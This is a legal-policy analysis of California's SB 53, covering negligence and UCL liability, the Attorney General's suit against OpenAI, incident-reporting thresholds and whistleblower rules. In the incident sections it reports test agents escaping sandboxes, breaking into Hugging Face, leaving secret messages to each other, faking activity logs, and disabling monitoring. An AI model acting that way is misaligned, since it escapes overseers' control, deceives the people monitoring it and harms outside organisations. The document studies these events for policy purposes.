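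The California Legislature made SB 53's duties cumulative with those under other laws and stated in the closing provisions that they "do not limit any rights or remedies under existing law". An injured person therefore keeps every claim that existed before SB 53, and a developer cannot defeat one merely by showing that it published everything on time.

SB 53 also has no provision that keeps a developer's disclosures out of evidence, unlike some safety laws. Federal law, for example, bars people who sue over a plane crash from using the National Transportation Safety Board's accident report in court. SB 53 exempts incident reports and internal-risk summaries from public records requests, but this does not by itself stop a plaintiff from demanding the same documents from the developer during discovery, though a judge could limit who sees them.

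Plaintiffs are also likely to quote one of the act's opening findings, in which the Legislature gives transparency as its aim and adds that "collective safety will depend in part on frontier developers taking due care". "Due care" is a term from negligence law. But a finding imposes no duty, and a developer could argue that lawmakers recognized the importance of care and chose not to require it.

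### From a broken promise to a legal claim

To win a negligence case, a plaintiff must show that the developer owed a duty of care, that it took less care than a reasonable developer would have, and that this failure caused a kind of loss the law compensates. A frontier AI framework mainly helps to show that the developer took too little care. California courts have long let plaintiffs use a company's own safety rules as evidence of the care required, and a jury may be impressed that the developer itself thought a precaution necessary. If several developers promise the same precaution, their frameworks together suggest what Transformer's *SB 53 might actually pass* called an "industry standard". A published risk assessment can also show that the developer foresaw the danger.

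But a company's own rules do not set the legal standard of care. A developer that promises to test a model every month, when a careful competitor would test it twice a year, can break its promise without being careless. If every broken promise counted as negligence, developers would have good reason to promise little, and SB 53 leaves them free to write vague frameworks. A developer that followed a framework much like its competitors' may also use it as evidence that it took ordinary care. That would not settle the matter, because a whole industry can be careless. In 1932 a federal appeals court held tugboat owners liable for not having working radios, although few tugs carried them.

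California's Evidence Code bars a plaintiff from proving negligence by showing that the defendant took a new precaution after the accident. If a developer tightened its framework in response to an accident, the plaintiff usually couldn't use that change to prove the old framework was inadequate.

The plaintiff must also show that the developer's failure was a substantial factor in causing the harm. SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk requires only that a model could "materially contribute" to a disaster. Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* notes that the definition lacks the stricter causal language in New York's RAISE bill, which included the words "substantial factor". A developer's published finding that its model poses a catastrophic risk would therefore not prove that the model caused a particular injury.

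Negligence law also gives little protection against purely financial losses. When a gas leak near Los Angeles drove thousands of people from their homes, local businesses lost customers but suffered no property damage. The California Supreme Court rejected the businesses' negligence claims in 2019. A company that loses sales because an AI agent disabled somebody else's computers could face the same obstacle.

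A plaintiff who can show that the developer broke a statute may not need to prove carelessness separately. This doctrine is called negligence per se, and in California it creates a presumption that the defendant failed to take due care. The plaintiff must show that:

- the defendant violated a statute or regulation;
- the violation caused death, or injury to a person or property;
- the event was of the kind that the statute was designed to prevent;
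- the plaintiff belonged to the group that the statute was designed to protect.

A broken framework promise meets the first condition, because it violates SB 53. The third is the hardest to meet, because it depends on what SB 53 was designed to prevent. One could argue that the law was designed to prevent ignorance about catastrophic risk, in which case hardly any accident qualifies. On a broader reading, it was designed to prevent the catastrophes themselves, but those involve more than 50 casualties or $1 billion of damage. A plaintiff with a smaller loss would have to argue that an attack by unsupervised AI agents is the same kind of event however much harm it does.

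A judge might also hesitate to apply the presumption because each developer writes its own framework. Two companies could do the same thing, and the law would presume only one careless because it had promised more. Even if the presumption applied, the developer could rebut it by showing that it did what a sensible person trying to obey the law would have done.

The Unfair Competition Law (UCL) is the most likely basis for a private lawsuit over a violation of SB 53 itself. It prohibits "unlawful, unfair or fraudulent" business practices. Because it covers "unlawful" practices, a violation of almost any other law can also violate the UCL, often even when that law gives private people no right to sue. A developer would argue that SB 53 leaves enforcement to the Attorney General, but SB 53's enforcement clause reserves only the penalty, which a private plaintiff under the UCL would not be seeking.

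The UCL gives private plaintiffs limited remedies. They can get a court order to stop the unfair practice and the return of money the defendant took from them, but no damages. Since 2004 they have also had to show that the practice cost them money or property. Public prosecutors do not have to show such a loss, and they can also seek penalties of up to $2,500 for each violation. In 2022 an appeals court upheld about $302 million in penalties against Johnson & Johnson for misleading doctors and patients about pelvic mesh implants, at $1,250 for each misleading communication.

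A developer's customers and investors could also sue over misleading safety statements. A customer must generally show that it relied on the statement and lost money, as a hospital might if it bought a model because the developer falsely claimed to have tested its safeguards. An investor suing for securities fraud must show that the company knowingly or recklessly made an important false statement, and that the investor relied on it and lost money when the truth came out. Courts often dismiss claims over remarks such as "we take safety seriously" because they consider them too vague to mislead anyone, but claims over a framework's precise commitments are harder to dismiss.

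Neither consumer nor securities suits compensate a stranger harmed by the model. SB 53's good-faith exemption, which the California State Assembly listed among the late changes to the bill, does not change consumer or securities law.

### A $20 million loss

Suppose a large frontier developer's framework promises that the company will test its models' hacking skills only on computers with no route to the internet, and that a person will watch every test. To save time, an engineer connects the computers to the internet and leaves a test running overnight unwatched. The models break into a parts distributor's systems, wipe its order database and stop its deliveries for a week. The distributor spends $5 million rebuilding the database and loses $15 million in profits on missed sales. It has never dealt with the developer or read its framework.

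The Attorney General has the simplest case, because the broken promises are violations of SB 53. If a court counted the open connection and the unwatched test as separate violations, the developer would owe at most $1 million for each, or $2 million in all, and none of it would go to the distributor.

In a negligence suit, the distributor could show the jury two precautions that the developer had promised and then skipped. The developer might reply that the distributor's poor security let the agents in. If the jury put a quarter of the blame on the distributor, a $20 million award would fall to $15 million. The developer could not argue in its defence that the agents had acted on their own, because a California law, Assembly Bill 316, has barred that argument since January 2026.

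The distributor's claim is much stronger because the agents wiped its data. It can argue that the agents damaged its property and that this damage caused its lost profits, though the developer might dispute whether data counts as property for this purpose. If the agents had instead disabled an ordering website that the distributor shared with its competitors, without touching the distributor's own systems, the whole $20 million would be a purely financial loss. The distributor would then probably recover nothing in negligence, even if the developer had clearly broken its framework.

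The distributor's other claims add little. It could ask the judge to presume carelessness because the developer violated SB 53, but its loss is only 2 percent of the $1 billion threshold in the statute's definition of catastrophic risk, and the judge might well find that SB 53 was not designed to prevent such a loss. Under the UCL, the distributor could seek an order requiring the developer to isolate its tests, but not restitution, because the developer took no money from it. A claim for deception fails because the distributor did not rely on the framework.

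Almost all the money a developer had to pay would therefore come from ordinary negligence law, which would have applied without SB 53. The statute would help plaintiffs by ensuring that they had a written promise to show the jury. That help may be small in suits against the biggest companies, since the Legislature found that the major developers were already publishing frameworks voluntarily. It would matter more in suits against a developer that would otherwise have published nothing, or would have withdrawn an awkward promise without explanation.

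### California's suit against OpenAI

On 16 November 2026 Attorney General Rob Bonta sued OpenAI in San Francisco Superior Court over incidents involving its agents, including the July attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. He had opened a formal investigation in September. The defendants are the OpenAI Foundation, OpenAI Group PBC and up to 100 parties whom the state may name later.

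The complaint makes two claims, one under the UCL and one for public nuisance, according to International Business Times UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026). None of the main press accounts mentions a claim under SB 53. The complaint could still cite SB 53 as a law that OpenAI allegedly broke, since the UCL covers "unlawful" practices. But the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI* (2026) describes the case in terms of "unfair" and "fraudulent" practices, and International Business Times UK describes allegations of misleading safety statements and unauthorised access to other organisations' systems.

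If Bonta left SB 53 out, he gave up the chance of larger penalties, since the maximum for a single violation of SB 53 is 400 times the maximum under the UCL. He may have had several reasons. He wants a court to order changes to the company's practices and the surrender of profits, and SB 53's penalty clause provides for neither. The law's ban on false statements covers only statements about catastrophic risk and compliance with the framework. To penalise a breach of the framework, he would also have to identify the promise that OpenAI broke.

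Bonta alleges in the complaint that OpenAI misled the public about the safety of its tests. According to The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks* (2026), his office says OpenAI promised strict controls and constant oversight while ignoring or missing signs that its agents had escaped. The state also says OpenAI admitted to investigators that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. International Business Times UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face* reports that OpenAI had publicly reported 27 such incidents by the time of the suit, and cautions that the larger figure does not mean 80 successful attacks.

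Bonta also uses OpenAI's publications against it. Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) reports that he cited the company's October disclosure that agents it used internally could suppress alerts and disable monitoring, and a research report, published a month later, that found models become harder to supervise as they grow more capable. Opponents of disclosure laws fear this kind of use, but the press accounts do not trace any of the evidence to a document that SB 53 required. NPR's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026) says that OpenAI had begun disclosing some of the incidents voluntarily, and the figure of 80 came from the company's dealings with Bonta's office.

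The public nuisance claim does not depend on a broken promise. A public nuisance is an unreasonable interference with the health, safety or property of a whole community or a large number of people. The state argues that the potential harm from OpenAI's unsafe tests outweighs their social value. If the court agreed and ordered OpenAI to isolate and monitor its tests, the order would impose duties on one company without a new statute. The case would then resemble the burdensome litigation in OpenAI's CEQA comparison, except that the duties would come from nuisance law.

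Bonta seeks court orders to change OpenAI's practices, the return of money or property it acquired through unfair competition, the surrender of profits from the alleged misconduct, and $2,500 from each defendant for each violation. If the court counted 80 incidents as 80 violations, the two named companies would together owe $400,000. The state could seek far more by counting misleading statements or the people who saw them. NPR says the state wants "monetary damages", but the fuller accounts list no compensation for victims, and the UCL does not provide any. Hugging Face would have to sue separately to recover its losses.

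OpenAI's spokesman, Drew Pusateri, said the suit appeared to single out the company over "a challenge that's been identified by every major AI lab". He pointed to the technical and independent reports OpenAI had published, its stronger safeguards and its notices to affected organisations, and said the company would keep cooperating with Bonta's office. But according to the complaint, OpenAI answered subpoenas with "just a smattering of publicly available information", blog posts and redacted messages. No court has yet ruled on any of the allegations.

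### Other suits over AI safety

Four days before Bonta sued, four nonprofits asked the same court for a much broader order against Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI division. The order would stop the companies from developing or deploying any system more capable than their best current model. Athrappully (2026), in *AI Labs Say Their Tech Could Kill Everyone*, reports that the suit is based on the UCL. The plaintiffs argue, among other things, that the companies violated a California public policy of promoting the safe development of frontier AI.

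His account leaves out where the nonprofits find that policy. SB 53 would be an obvious source, and if they rely on it, this case comes closer than Bonta's to turning a disclosure law into a limit on development. A serious objection would be that the Legislature considered how to make frontier AI safer and chose to require publication, so a court would have to find a ban on more capable models in a law that permits companies to build them.

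The nonprofits also have to show that the companies' conduct cost them money or property. They say they diverted resources from other work to deal with the threat, according to Boston 25 News' *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models*. The California Supreme Court accepted this type of injury in a 2023 case brought by a doctors' association, as long as the spending was not simply a cost of the lawsuit. The nonprofits could therefore be allowed to sue even if no AI agent has attacked them.

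Their complaint also uses the companies' own warnings against them. According to Athrappully, it cites a 10 November filing with the federal securities regulator in which Anthropic said that losses from an AI catastrophe might be too large for the entire insurance industry to cover. Securities law gives a company about to sell shares to the public strong reasons to disclose such a risk, with or without SB 53.

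Several earlier suits against OpenAI concern harm to ChatGPT users. The parents of Adam Raine, a California teenager who died by suicide, sued in August 2025, before Newsom signed SB 53, alleging that ChatGPT caused his death. MLex's *California litigation over chatbot safety* lists claims for defective design, failure to warn, negligence, wrongful death and unfair competition.

Florida sued OpenAI in June 2026 under its consumer protection law and judge-made common law. It wants the court to find that OpenAI breached its duty of care to Florida consumers and created a public nuisance, according to EPIC's *Florida Sues OpenAI and Sam Altman*. Hindustan Times' *Nonprofit groups sue OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and SpaceX's AI division* reported that Florida also asked the judge in September to stop OpenAI from developing new models without outside oversight, and that the request was still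 pending in mid-November. Eight more states sued in October, seeking penalties and an order preventing OpenAI from building models that improve themselves unless it can ensure that they are aligned with human values.

These cases are evidence against the view that SB 53 opened the way to lawsuits over harm. Florida is seeking both liability for harm and court orders governing conduct without relying on California's statute. Plaintiffs in California may later use SB 53 documents to strengthen similar claims, but no court is known to have held a developer liable for an injury even partly because of something it published under SB 53.

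### Alleged violations of SB 53

The Midas Project, a nonprofit that monitors AI companies, has made the best-known public accusations under SB 53. In February 2026 it said that OpenAI had broken its framework by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model that the company had decided to treat as a high cybersecurity risk. The Midas Project argued that the framework required additional safeguards against a model deceiving people or sabotaging its work, and that OpenAI had released GPT-5.3-Codex without them.

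OpenAI denied breaking the law. It said that its framework was ambiguously worded and that the additional safeguards applied only to models that combined high cyber capability with the ability to work autonomously over long periods, which it did not believe GPT-5.3-Codex could do. SB 53 has no rule for interpreting unclear promises. Courts often read an ambiguous contract against the party that wrote it. If they read frameworks the same way, vague promises would become riskier for developers, but a judge might think it unfair to penalise a company for breaking a rule whose meaning was uncertain.

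In September the Midas Project made further accusations against OpenAI, according to Capital's *OpenAI, acuzată că a încălcat de mai multe ori legea AI*, a Romanian account of Fortune's reporting. OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework, published in May, calls for each new model to be rated from one to three in four areas: cyberattacks; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear dangers; harmful manipulation; and loss of control. The Midas Project said that OpenAI had not published these ratings for the preview version of GPT-5.6, GPT-5.6 itself or GPT-6 Astra.

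OpenAI said it complied with California law. It had assessed the models under its older Preparedness Framework, which it described as the basis of its approach to the gravest risks. It said the newer document explains how its practices meet regulatory requirements. The Midas Project replied that the Preparedness Framework has no separate assessment for loss of control, one of the dangers named in SB 53.

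If OpenAI never assigned the ratings, it may have failed to comply with its own framework. If it assigned them but did not publish them, its system cards may not have met SB 53's requirement to summarise the results of its risk assessments. The missing manipulation rating may not matter under SB 53, because the statute does not list manipulation among the routes to catastrophic risk.

No penalty or lawsuit based directly on SB 53 appears to have become public by mid-November 2026. The only enforcement so far has come from outsiders, who compare companies' promises with their published documents. Companies have disputed these comparisons.

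### Bills that would protect developers from suits

Published safety plans could also reduce liability. Illinois's SB 3444, introduced in 2026, proposed to protect frontier developers from liability for "critical harms", meaning disasters with mass casualties or around a billion dollars of damage. To qualify, a developer would have to publish its safety and transparency reports and must not have caused the disaster intentionally or recklessly. A published plan would therefore help block a claim even if the developer had been careless, whereas in an ordinary negligence case it is evidence that the jury can weigh for or against the developer.

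Early versions of California's SB 813, from 2025, would have let state-approved private bodies certify AI models. A developer sued over an injury or property damage could have used the certificate in its defense. The argument for this arrangement is that developers would submit to outside checks if doing so made lawsuits less likely. The objections are that victims would bear the losses from whatever the certifier missed, and that certifiers competing for business might be lenient with developers.

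The two bills would treat the parts distributor differently. The Illinois bill covers only disasters far larger than the distributor's $20 million loss, so the distributor could sue as before. The early version of SB 813 was aimed at ordinary injury and property claims, and a certificate could have helped the developer defend itself even though it had broken its own framework. Neither bill would simply have tightened the rules on developers, because each would have required more safety work or disclosure while making it harder to sue.

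No state appears to have enacted a rule that makes frontier developers, as a class, liable for the harm their models cause. The lawsuits of 2026 support this conclusion, because Bonta, Florida and the nonprofits relied on general consumer and nuisance law when they had every reason to use such a rule if one existed. The closest California law is Assembly Bill 316, which applies to anyone who develops, modifies or uses AI. It removes one defense, but the injured person must still prove a claim under some other law. The recommendations that Newsom's expert panel published in the week of Bonta's suit, as CalMatters lists them, would add audits, safety standards and a shutdown authority, but no rule of liability for harm.

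## Incident reporting and the Hugging Face breach of July 2026

Since 1 January 2026, SB 53 has required frontier developers to report critical safety incidents to Cal OES. In July, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face's systems, and state officials concluded that the law did not require OpenAI to report the breach. Their conclusion depends on how the law defines a critical safety incident.

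### What counts as a critical safety incident

The California Legislature listed four kinds of incident:

1. a death or physical injury caused by someone gaining access to a frontier model's weights, altering them or taking them without authority;
2. actual harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised;
3. a loss of control over a frontier model that kills or physically injures someone;
4. a frontier model's use of deceptive techniques against its own developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring, if this happens "outside of the context of an evaluation designed to elicit this behavior" and in a way that "demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk".

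A developer must report stolen weights or a loss of control if even one person is injured as a result. If nobody is hurt, it has to report only a catastrophe or a model's dangerous deception of its developer. It would not have to report a runaway agent that injured nobody but did $900 million of damage, just short of the $1 billion threshold for a catastrophic risk, unless the agent had also deceived its developer. The developer in the earlier example, whose agents cost a parts distributor $20 million, would not have to report that loss either.

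People who followed the bill in the news could easily have expected broader reporting requirements. A California Senate press release gave "major cyber-attacks, or loss of model control" as examples of what companies would have to report, and didn't mention injuries. The Los Angeles Times article *Newsom signs AI transparency bill prioritizing safety* (2025) described the reportable incidents as "cyberattacks or unsafe behavior by autonomous AI systems". The July attack fits both descriptions.

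### Deadlines and confidentiality

A frontier developer must report a critical safety incident within 15 days of discovering it, compared with 72 hours under New York's RAISE Act. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, the developer must also tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection explained that the developer would still have to file the report with Cal OES after giving that warning. Three trade groups objected that a company might not know all the facts within 15 days. The law partly addresses this objection by letting developers amend a report when they learn more.

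The 24-hour rule applies only to an event that already qualifies as a critical safety incident. The committee's example was a developer discovering that its model had helped develop a bioweapon. If nobody had yet released the weapon, it would have caused no harm, so the discovery would seem to fall outside the final text's definition unless the model had also deceived its developer. The same would apply to an agent about to cut off a hospital's power, until a patient was hurt.

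A report must give the date of the incident, a short description, the reasons it qualifies, and whether it involved internal use of the model. Members of the public can also submit reports, so a victim such as Hugging Face could presumably file one. Cal OES must review reports from frontier developers but can choose whether to review those from the public. The law encourages, but does not require, developers to report incidents involving less powerful models.

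The Legislature exempted incident reports from the public records law because releasing details could threaten public safety or hinder the response. Cal OES and the Attorney General may send a report to the Legislature, the governor, the federal government or another state agency after strongly considering any risk to trade secrets or security.

From 1 January 2027, Cal OES must also send the Legislature and the governor an annual report of anonymised, aggregated information about the critical safety incidents it has reviewed. The report does not have to include events that didn't meet the definition of a critical safety incident, so the first one could leave out the Hugging Face attack.

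### Why most incidents must involve harm

The bill before the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection in July 2025 had a much wider definition of an incident. Unauthorised access to model weights counted even if it hurt nobody, and loss of control counted if it caused any property damage. A model deceiving its developer counted whether or not the deception showed a greater risk of catastrophe. The committee's amendments added a fifth kind of incident, a model first reaching one of the danger thresholds in its developer's own safety protocol, so the state could have learned of a dangerous capability before anything went wrong.

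The September amendments removed the fifth category and added the conditions about injury and catastrophic risk. The committee listed this among the changes made to address opponents' concerns, and said it limited certain categories "to those that actually result in harm". It did not explain further, but the change may have been a response to Chamber of Progress, which had objected that the bill made developers prepare for "hypothetical risks rather than addressing actual, demonstrable harms". A definition that requires an injury partly meets that objection.

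There were also practical arguments for a narrower definition. Under the July wording, a company might have had to report an engineer who opened a model weights file without permission and did nothing with it. Deaths and injuries are easier to recognise than near misses, which matters when a company faces a penalty for failing to report.

But the narrower definition fits poorly with the committee's stated purpose. In both July and September, the committee wrote that reporting should allow people to identify and mitigate potential harms "before escalating into catastrophes". It had also quoted the governor's working group on other industries, where governments collect reports of near misses as well as accidents. After September, the deception category was the only part of the definition that could warn the state before anyone was hurt.

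The Legislature made the change in only part of the act. In the chapter on whistleblowers, theft of model weights still counts as a critical safety incident even if the only harm is property damage. The drafters may have intended the difference or overlooked some of the earlier wording.

### The breach under each category

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for cybersecurity skills escaped from a closed test environment, reached the internet without permission and broke into Hugging Face's servers. About 700 agents took part in the attack, according to *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026), an article for the San Francisco news site Mission Local.

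Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at Cal OES, told legislators at a hearing on 10 August that the attack "did not meet the threshold" for a report under SB 53. The reason is clear for three of the four categories.

**Access to model weights.** The agents broke into another company's servers. Even if they had reached a frontier model's weights there, the attack would not have qualified, since the press accounts report no deaths or injuries.

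**Harm from a catastrophic risk.** The attack followed two of the statute's routes to catastrophe, since the agents evaded their developer's control and carried out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight. But nothing published suggests that the damage came anywhere near $1 billion. On the state's reading, a catastrophic risk materialises only when losses reach that scale. This is the more natural reading, because the statute defines the risk by the scale of the harm. One could still argue that the risk materialised on a small scale, because the kind of event the law was concerned with did some harm.

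SB 53 does not define "loss of control", but OpenAI lost control of its agents in any ordinary sense. The attack did not qualify because it caused no death or bodily injury. Under the bill's July 2025 wording, OpenAI would probably have had to report it, because that version also covered damage to property, including intangible property such as data.

Deception of the developer is the closest category, and the state's position is less secure here. Mission Local, citing an investigation by the AI research nonprofit METR, reports that the agents left secret messages for each other and faked parts of their activity logs. Developers rely on such logs to monitor their agents, so false entries look like a deceptive way of subverting that monitoring. OpenAI could reply that the agents changed the logs to do better on the test, and that any effect on monitoring was incidental.

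The attack also began during an evaluation, and Mission Local describes the law as covering incidents that happen outside one. The statutory exclusion is narrower, applying only to an evaluation designed to elicit "this behavior", meaning deception of the developer. OpenAI's test was meant to measure cybersecurity skill. If every evaluation were excluded, the words about its design would serve no purpose, and courts generally avoid reading a statute that way. Maginative's *Gov. Newsom Signs SB 53, Establishing AI Safety Reporting Requirements* also supported the narrower exclusion at the time of signing, with the example that developers would have to report an AI system they caught lying about its safety controls during routine testing.

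The last condition is that the deception "demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk". Hundreds of agents carried out an attack that nobody ordered and falsified some of the evidence, and a similar attack on a power grid or a hospital network could do far more damage. But these agents broke into one technology company and are not known to have hurt anyone. The word "demonstrates" seems to require more than a possibility, and the statute does not say what the increase should be measured against. A court could reasonably decide either way.

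Snow's statement also came before some of the most relevant evidence was public. METR and another research group, Redwood Research, published their investigation in late August, more than two weeks after the hearing. Cal OES may have learned about the falsified logs privately before then. In September, a spokesperson told Mission Local that SB 53 "is not intended to make every cybersecurity incident involving an AI company reportable". That is true, but it leaves open whether the deception made this incident reportable.

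SB 53 does not expressly give Cal OES the power to make binding rulings on what counts as an incident. The Attorney General can sue a large frontier developer for failing to report one, and a court would then have to interpret the definition. The press accounts of Bonta's November suit against OpenAI do not mention a failure-to-report claim.

If the deception category applied, the date OpenAI discovered the incident would also matter, because the 15-day reporting period runs from discovery. OpenAI has acknowledged detecting irregular activity in May. But the outside investigators looked only at the period from 26 June to 13 July, and they agreed not to examine how well the company had investigated and fixed the problem, so their report cannot show whether OpenAI should have recognised a reportable incident before the attack.

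### Calls to widen the definition

Wiener told Mission Local that he believed SB 1047 would have covered the attack because it offered the state "multiple" ways to respond. He has a good case, since a safety incident under SB 1047 did not have to injure anyone. It could be a model acting on its own in a way no user had requested, or a critical failure of technical controls. But the incident also had to demonstrably increase the risk of a critical harm, so OpenAI could have raised much the same objection it could now raise under SB 53's deception category.

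Wiener also wrote SB 53, including the narrower definition his critics had wanted. Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the privacy committee, said at the August hearing that it was "no secret" that no frontier company had met the law's reporting thresholds when it passed.

Newsom's spokesperson defended the law, saying it "was designed to be updated based on evolving threats and needs". But the Department of Technology's yearly review covers only which companies and models the law applies to, so changing the definition of an incident would require a separate proposal and a new law.

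By September the governor had ordered state agencies to recommend how to extend reporting to "a range of loss-of-control incidents", according to CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans after rejecting tougher law* (2026). His announcement, reprinted in Random Lengths News' *Newsom Orders AI Oversight, Advances AI "Kill Switch"* (2026), gave the Hugging Face attack as the example. The proposals that followed in November included a wider definition and a 48-hour deadline.

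Other incidents besides the attack on Hugging Face also fell below the threshold. Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken out of their test environments and into three outside organisations, and Meta reported unauthorised access by its systems. In early September, Reuters linked OpenAI's agents to the hijacking of a German website in May. According to Mission Local, SB 53 covered none of these. By 18 November the governor's office was referring to "dozens of recent incidents" in which models had escaped from testing (Random Lengths News, *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards*, 2026). A change addressing only the unusual features of the Hugging Face attack would therefore miss much of the problem.

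### What OpenAI asked for

On 21 August, before Newsom issued his order, OpenAI's global affairs team asked California on LinkedIn to strengthen SB 53. *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* (Constantin, 2026) described the company as the first major AI lab to do so. The headline slightly overstates the change in OpenAI's position. In August 2025 the company had asked California to accept compliance with other frameworks instead, and it was not on the Assembly privacy committee's list of registered opponents that September.

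OpenAI asked that developers be required to monitor frontier models during training and evaluation for potential serious incidents, which it defined as conduct that "could bypass a third party's security controls" and compromise that party's confidential information. It also asked that developers be required to strengthen cybersecurity throughout a model's development, so that models could not get around the developer's own security controls. Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws* reports that OpenAI also called SB 53 an "important foundation" and suggested that state laws could become the basis for a national standard.

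The published extracts from the request contain no proposal for a wider definition of a critical safety incident or a shorter deadline. If California adopted only the two changes OpenAI described, developers would have to watch for attacks like the one on Hugging Face but might not have to report them to the state. The extracts also do not mention independent audits, a required shutdown capability, higher penalties or liability for harm.

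OpenAI's definition of a serious incident is also narrow. It covers only incidents that endanger both another organisation's security controls and its confidential information. It would exclude a case where an agent took over a public website and replaced its front page without threatening confidential information. It would also exclude a case where an agent escaped from its test environment but never threatened another organisation, although the proposed security duty might apply to the escape.

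OpenAI's request also goes further than a new reporting rule. It would regulate developers' conduct by requiring monitoring and cybersecurity, whereas SB 53 currently lets each developer decide what to promise on these subjects. OpenAI had its own reasons for the request, since it was already rewriting its safety rules after the attack and a legal duty would put its competitors under similar requirements.

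### Reports received by Cal OES

Cal OES does not appear to have published the number of incident reports it has received. Bauer-Kahan said in August that it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53". A published total of zero would be hard to interpret, because it could mean either that nothing reportable had happened or that developers had failed to report incidents. The reports are confidential, so outsiders cannot easily find out which.

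A lower threshold would bring in more reports, and someone would have to decide which need attention first. In *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report with Scott Singer as lead writer, Ziosi and colleagues (2026) count "how to triage information about AI incidents" among the early choices that will shape California's management of AI risk for years. They also say California must make sure the government gets enough information about serious incidents. Michael Chen, one of the report's writers, has since joined Cal OES.

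These two aims can conflict. If California had required a report for every loss of control, OpenAI alone would have sent Cal OES more than 80 reports, by the state's count. Some would probably have described brief escapes that did no damage. Cal OES would have had to review them all, but SB 53 sets no deadline or order for those reviews.

Handling more reports would also cost more. In September 2025 the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection cited an estimate, based on the narrow definition, that Cal OES's work under SB 53 might cost in the low millions of dollars a year, depending on staffing.

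### A ratchet or a correction?

Someone who accepts the ratchet claim could read these events as an example of it. SB 53 created a reporting system with a high threshold, a widely publicised attack fell below it, and the gap became an argument for a stronger law. Advocates only had to argue that AI developers' existing duty to report incidents to the state should cover more of them, which is easier than arguing for a new duty. This resembles Volokh's enforcement mechanism, in which people who might have opposed a law come to support tightening it once they see it fail.

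The other reading is that the attack exposed a mistake in the law. The July 2025 definition would probably have covered the attack, but legislators narrowed it in September to satisfy opponents. Restoring some of the old wording would correct that decision without committing California to any of SB 1047's stricter duties.

The way the attack became public supports this second reading. OpenAI and the outside investigators revealed the details, and SB 53 played no apparent part. Without the law, people would have learned much the same things and had at least as much reason to demand mandatory reporting. Members of Congress demanded records from OpenAI even though there was no comprehensive federal AI law. The pressure therefore seems to have come mainly from the attack, though SB 53 did give California a definition to amend.

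A wider definition would also still require only disclosure, so a developer could report each escape and otherwise keep testing its models as before. OpenAI's proposal would limit that freedom by requiring monitoring and better security, so it is stronger evidence for the ratchet claim than a lower reporting threshold would be.

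## Whistleblower protection

If a developer does not report a critical safety incident, Cal OES may learn of it only from someone inside the company. SB 53 added a chapter to California's Labor Code that protects some employees from retaliation. Their right to sue is the closest SB 53 comes to private liability, but it covers only how their employer treated them, not harm done by a model.

### Who can report what

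SB 53 gives its strongest protection to "covered employees", who are "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents". A frontier developer may not punish a covered employee for disclosing information, or use a policy or contract to prevent the disclosure. To be protected, the employee must have reasonable cause to believe either that the developer has violated SB 53's transparency rules or that its activities pose a "specific and substantial danger to the public health or safety" arising from a catastrophic risk.

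SB 53 lets covered employees report a danger even if the developer has broken no law. California's general whistleblower law, section 1102.5 of the Labor Code, protects employees in every industry, but only when they report a legal violation. The three trade groups that wanted SB 53 amended preferred that rule because it gives companies a clear standard, whereas engineers may reasonably disagree about what counts as a danger. The governor's working group had pointed out a drawback of protecting only reports of legal violations, which is that a company could release a model in breach of its own safety policy without doing anything illegal.

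The danger must still be very large. LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*, a legal analysis from January 2026, notes that neither a risk of 49 deaths nor a risk of hundreds of deaths spread over separate incidents would qualify. The exclusion for lawful federal activity applies here too. Luskin (2025) objected in *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections* that lawful activity can be deadly, citing the government's atomic bomb tests in Nevada. Unlike the rest of SB 53, the chapter covers dangers from a frontier developer's smaller models as well as its frontier models.

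A covered employee can take the information to the Attorney General, a federal authority, a superior, or another covered employee with the power to investigate or fix the problem. Luskin and LawAI doubt whether a member of Congress counts as a federal authority. The list does not include journalists, the public, or Cal OES, although Cal OES receives the companies' own incident reports.

### Notices and anonymous reports

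Every frontier developer must tell its covered employees about these rights. It can either keep a notice posted at work, with equivalent notice for new and remote staff, or send each covered employee a written notice every year and make sure they acknowledge it.

A large frontier developer must also give covered employees an internal channel for reporting dangers or violations anonymously. It must send the person who made a report monthly updates on its investigation and response. At least once a quarter, it must share the reports and responses with its officers and directors, except for any officer or director accused in the report.

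LawAI found that an employee needs only good faith to use SB 53's anonymous reporting channel, but needs reasonable cause to win a retaliation claim under the new chapter. An employee with an honest but poorly founded worry could therefore use the channel properly, lose their anonymity, and have no claim under the chapter if the company then punished them. SB 53 does not expressly forbid a company from finding out who made a report, which may be easy if only a few people knew about the problem.

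LawAI also says the outside channels do not guarantee confidentiality, which is only partly right. SB 53 lets covered employees use the Attorney General's existing whistleblower hotline, and according to the California State Assembly, officials must keep a caller's identity confidential during their initial review.

### Suing over retaliation

The rules of proof favour the employee. Suppose a developer lays off 200 people, including an evaluator who reported a danger two weeks earlier. She must show that her report more likely than not contributed to her layoff. The developer must then prove, by the stricter standard of "clear and convincing evidence", that it would have laid her off anyway for legitimate reasons.

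An employee who sues over retaliation can also ask for a temporary court order while the case continues, such as one returning her to her job. She only has to show reasonable cause to believe that the developer violated the whistleblower protections, and the judge must consider whether refusing the order would deter other employees from speaking up. An appeal does not suspend the order. If she wins the case, the court may make the developer pay her lawyers' fees.

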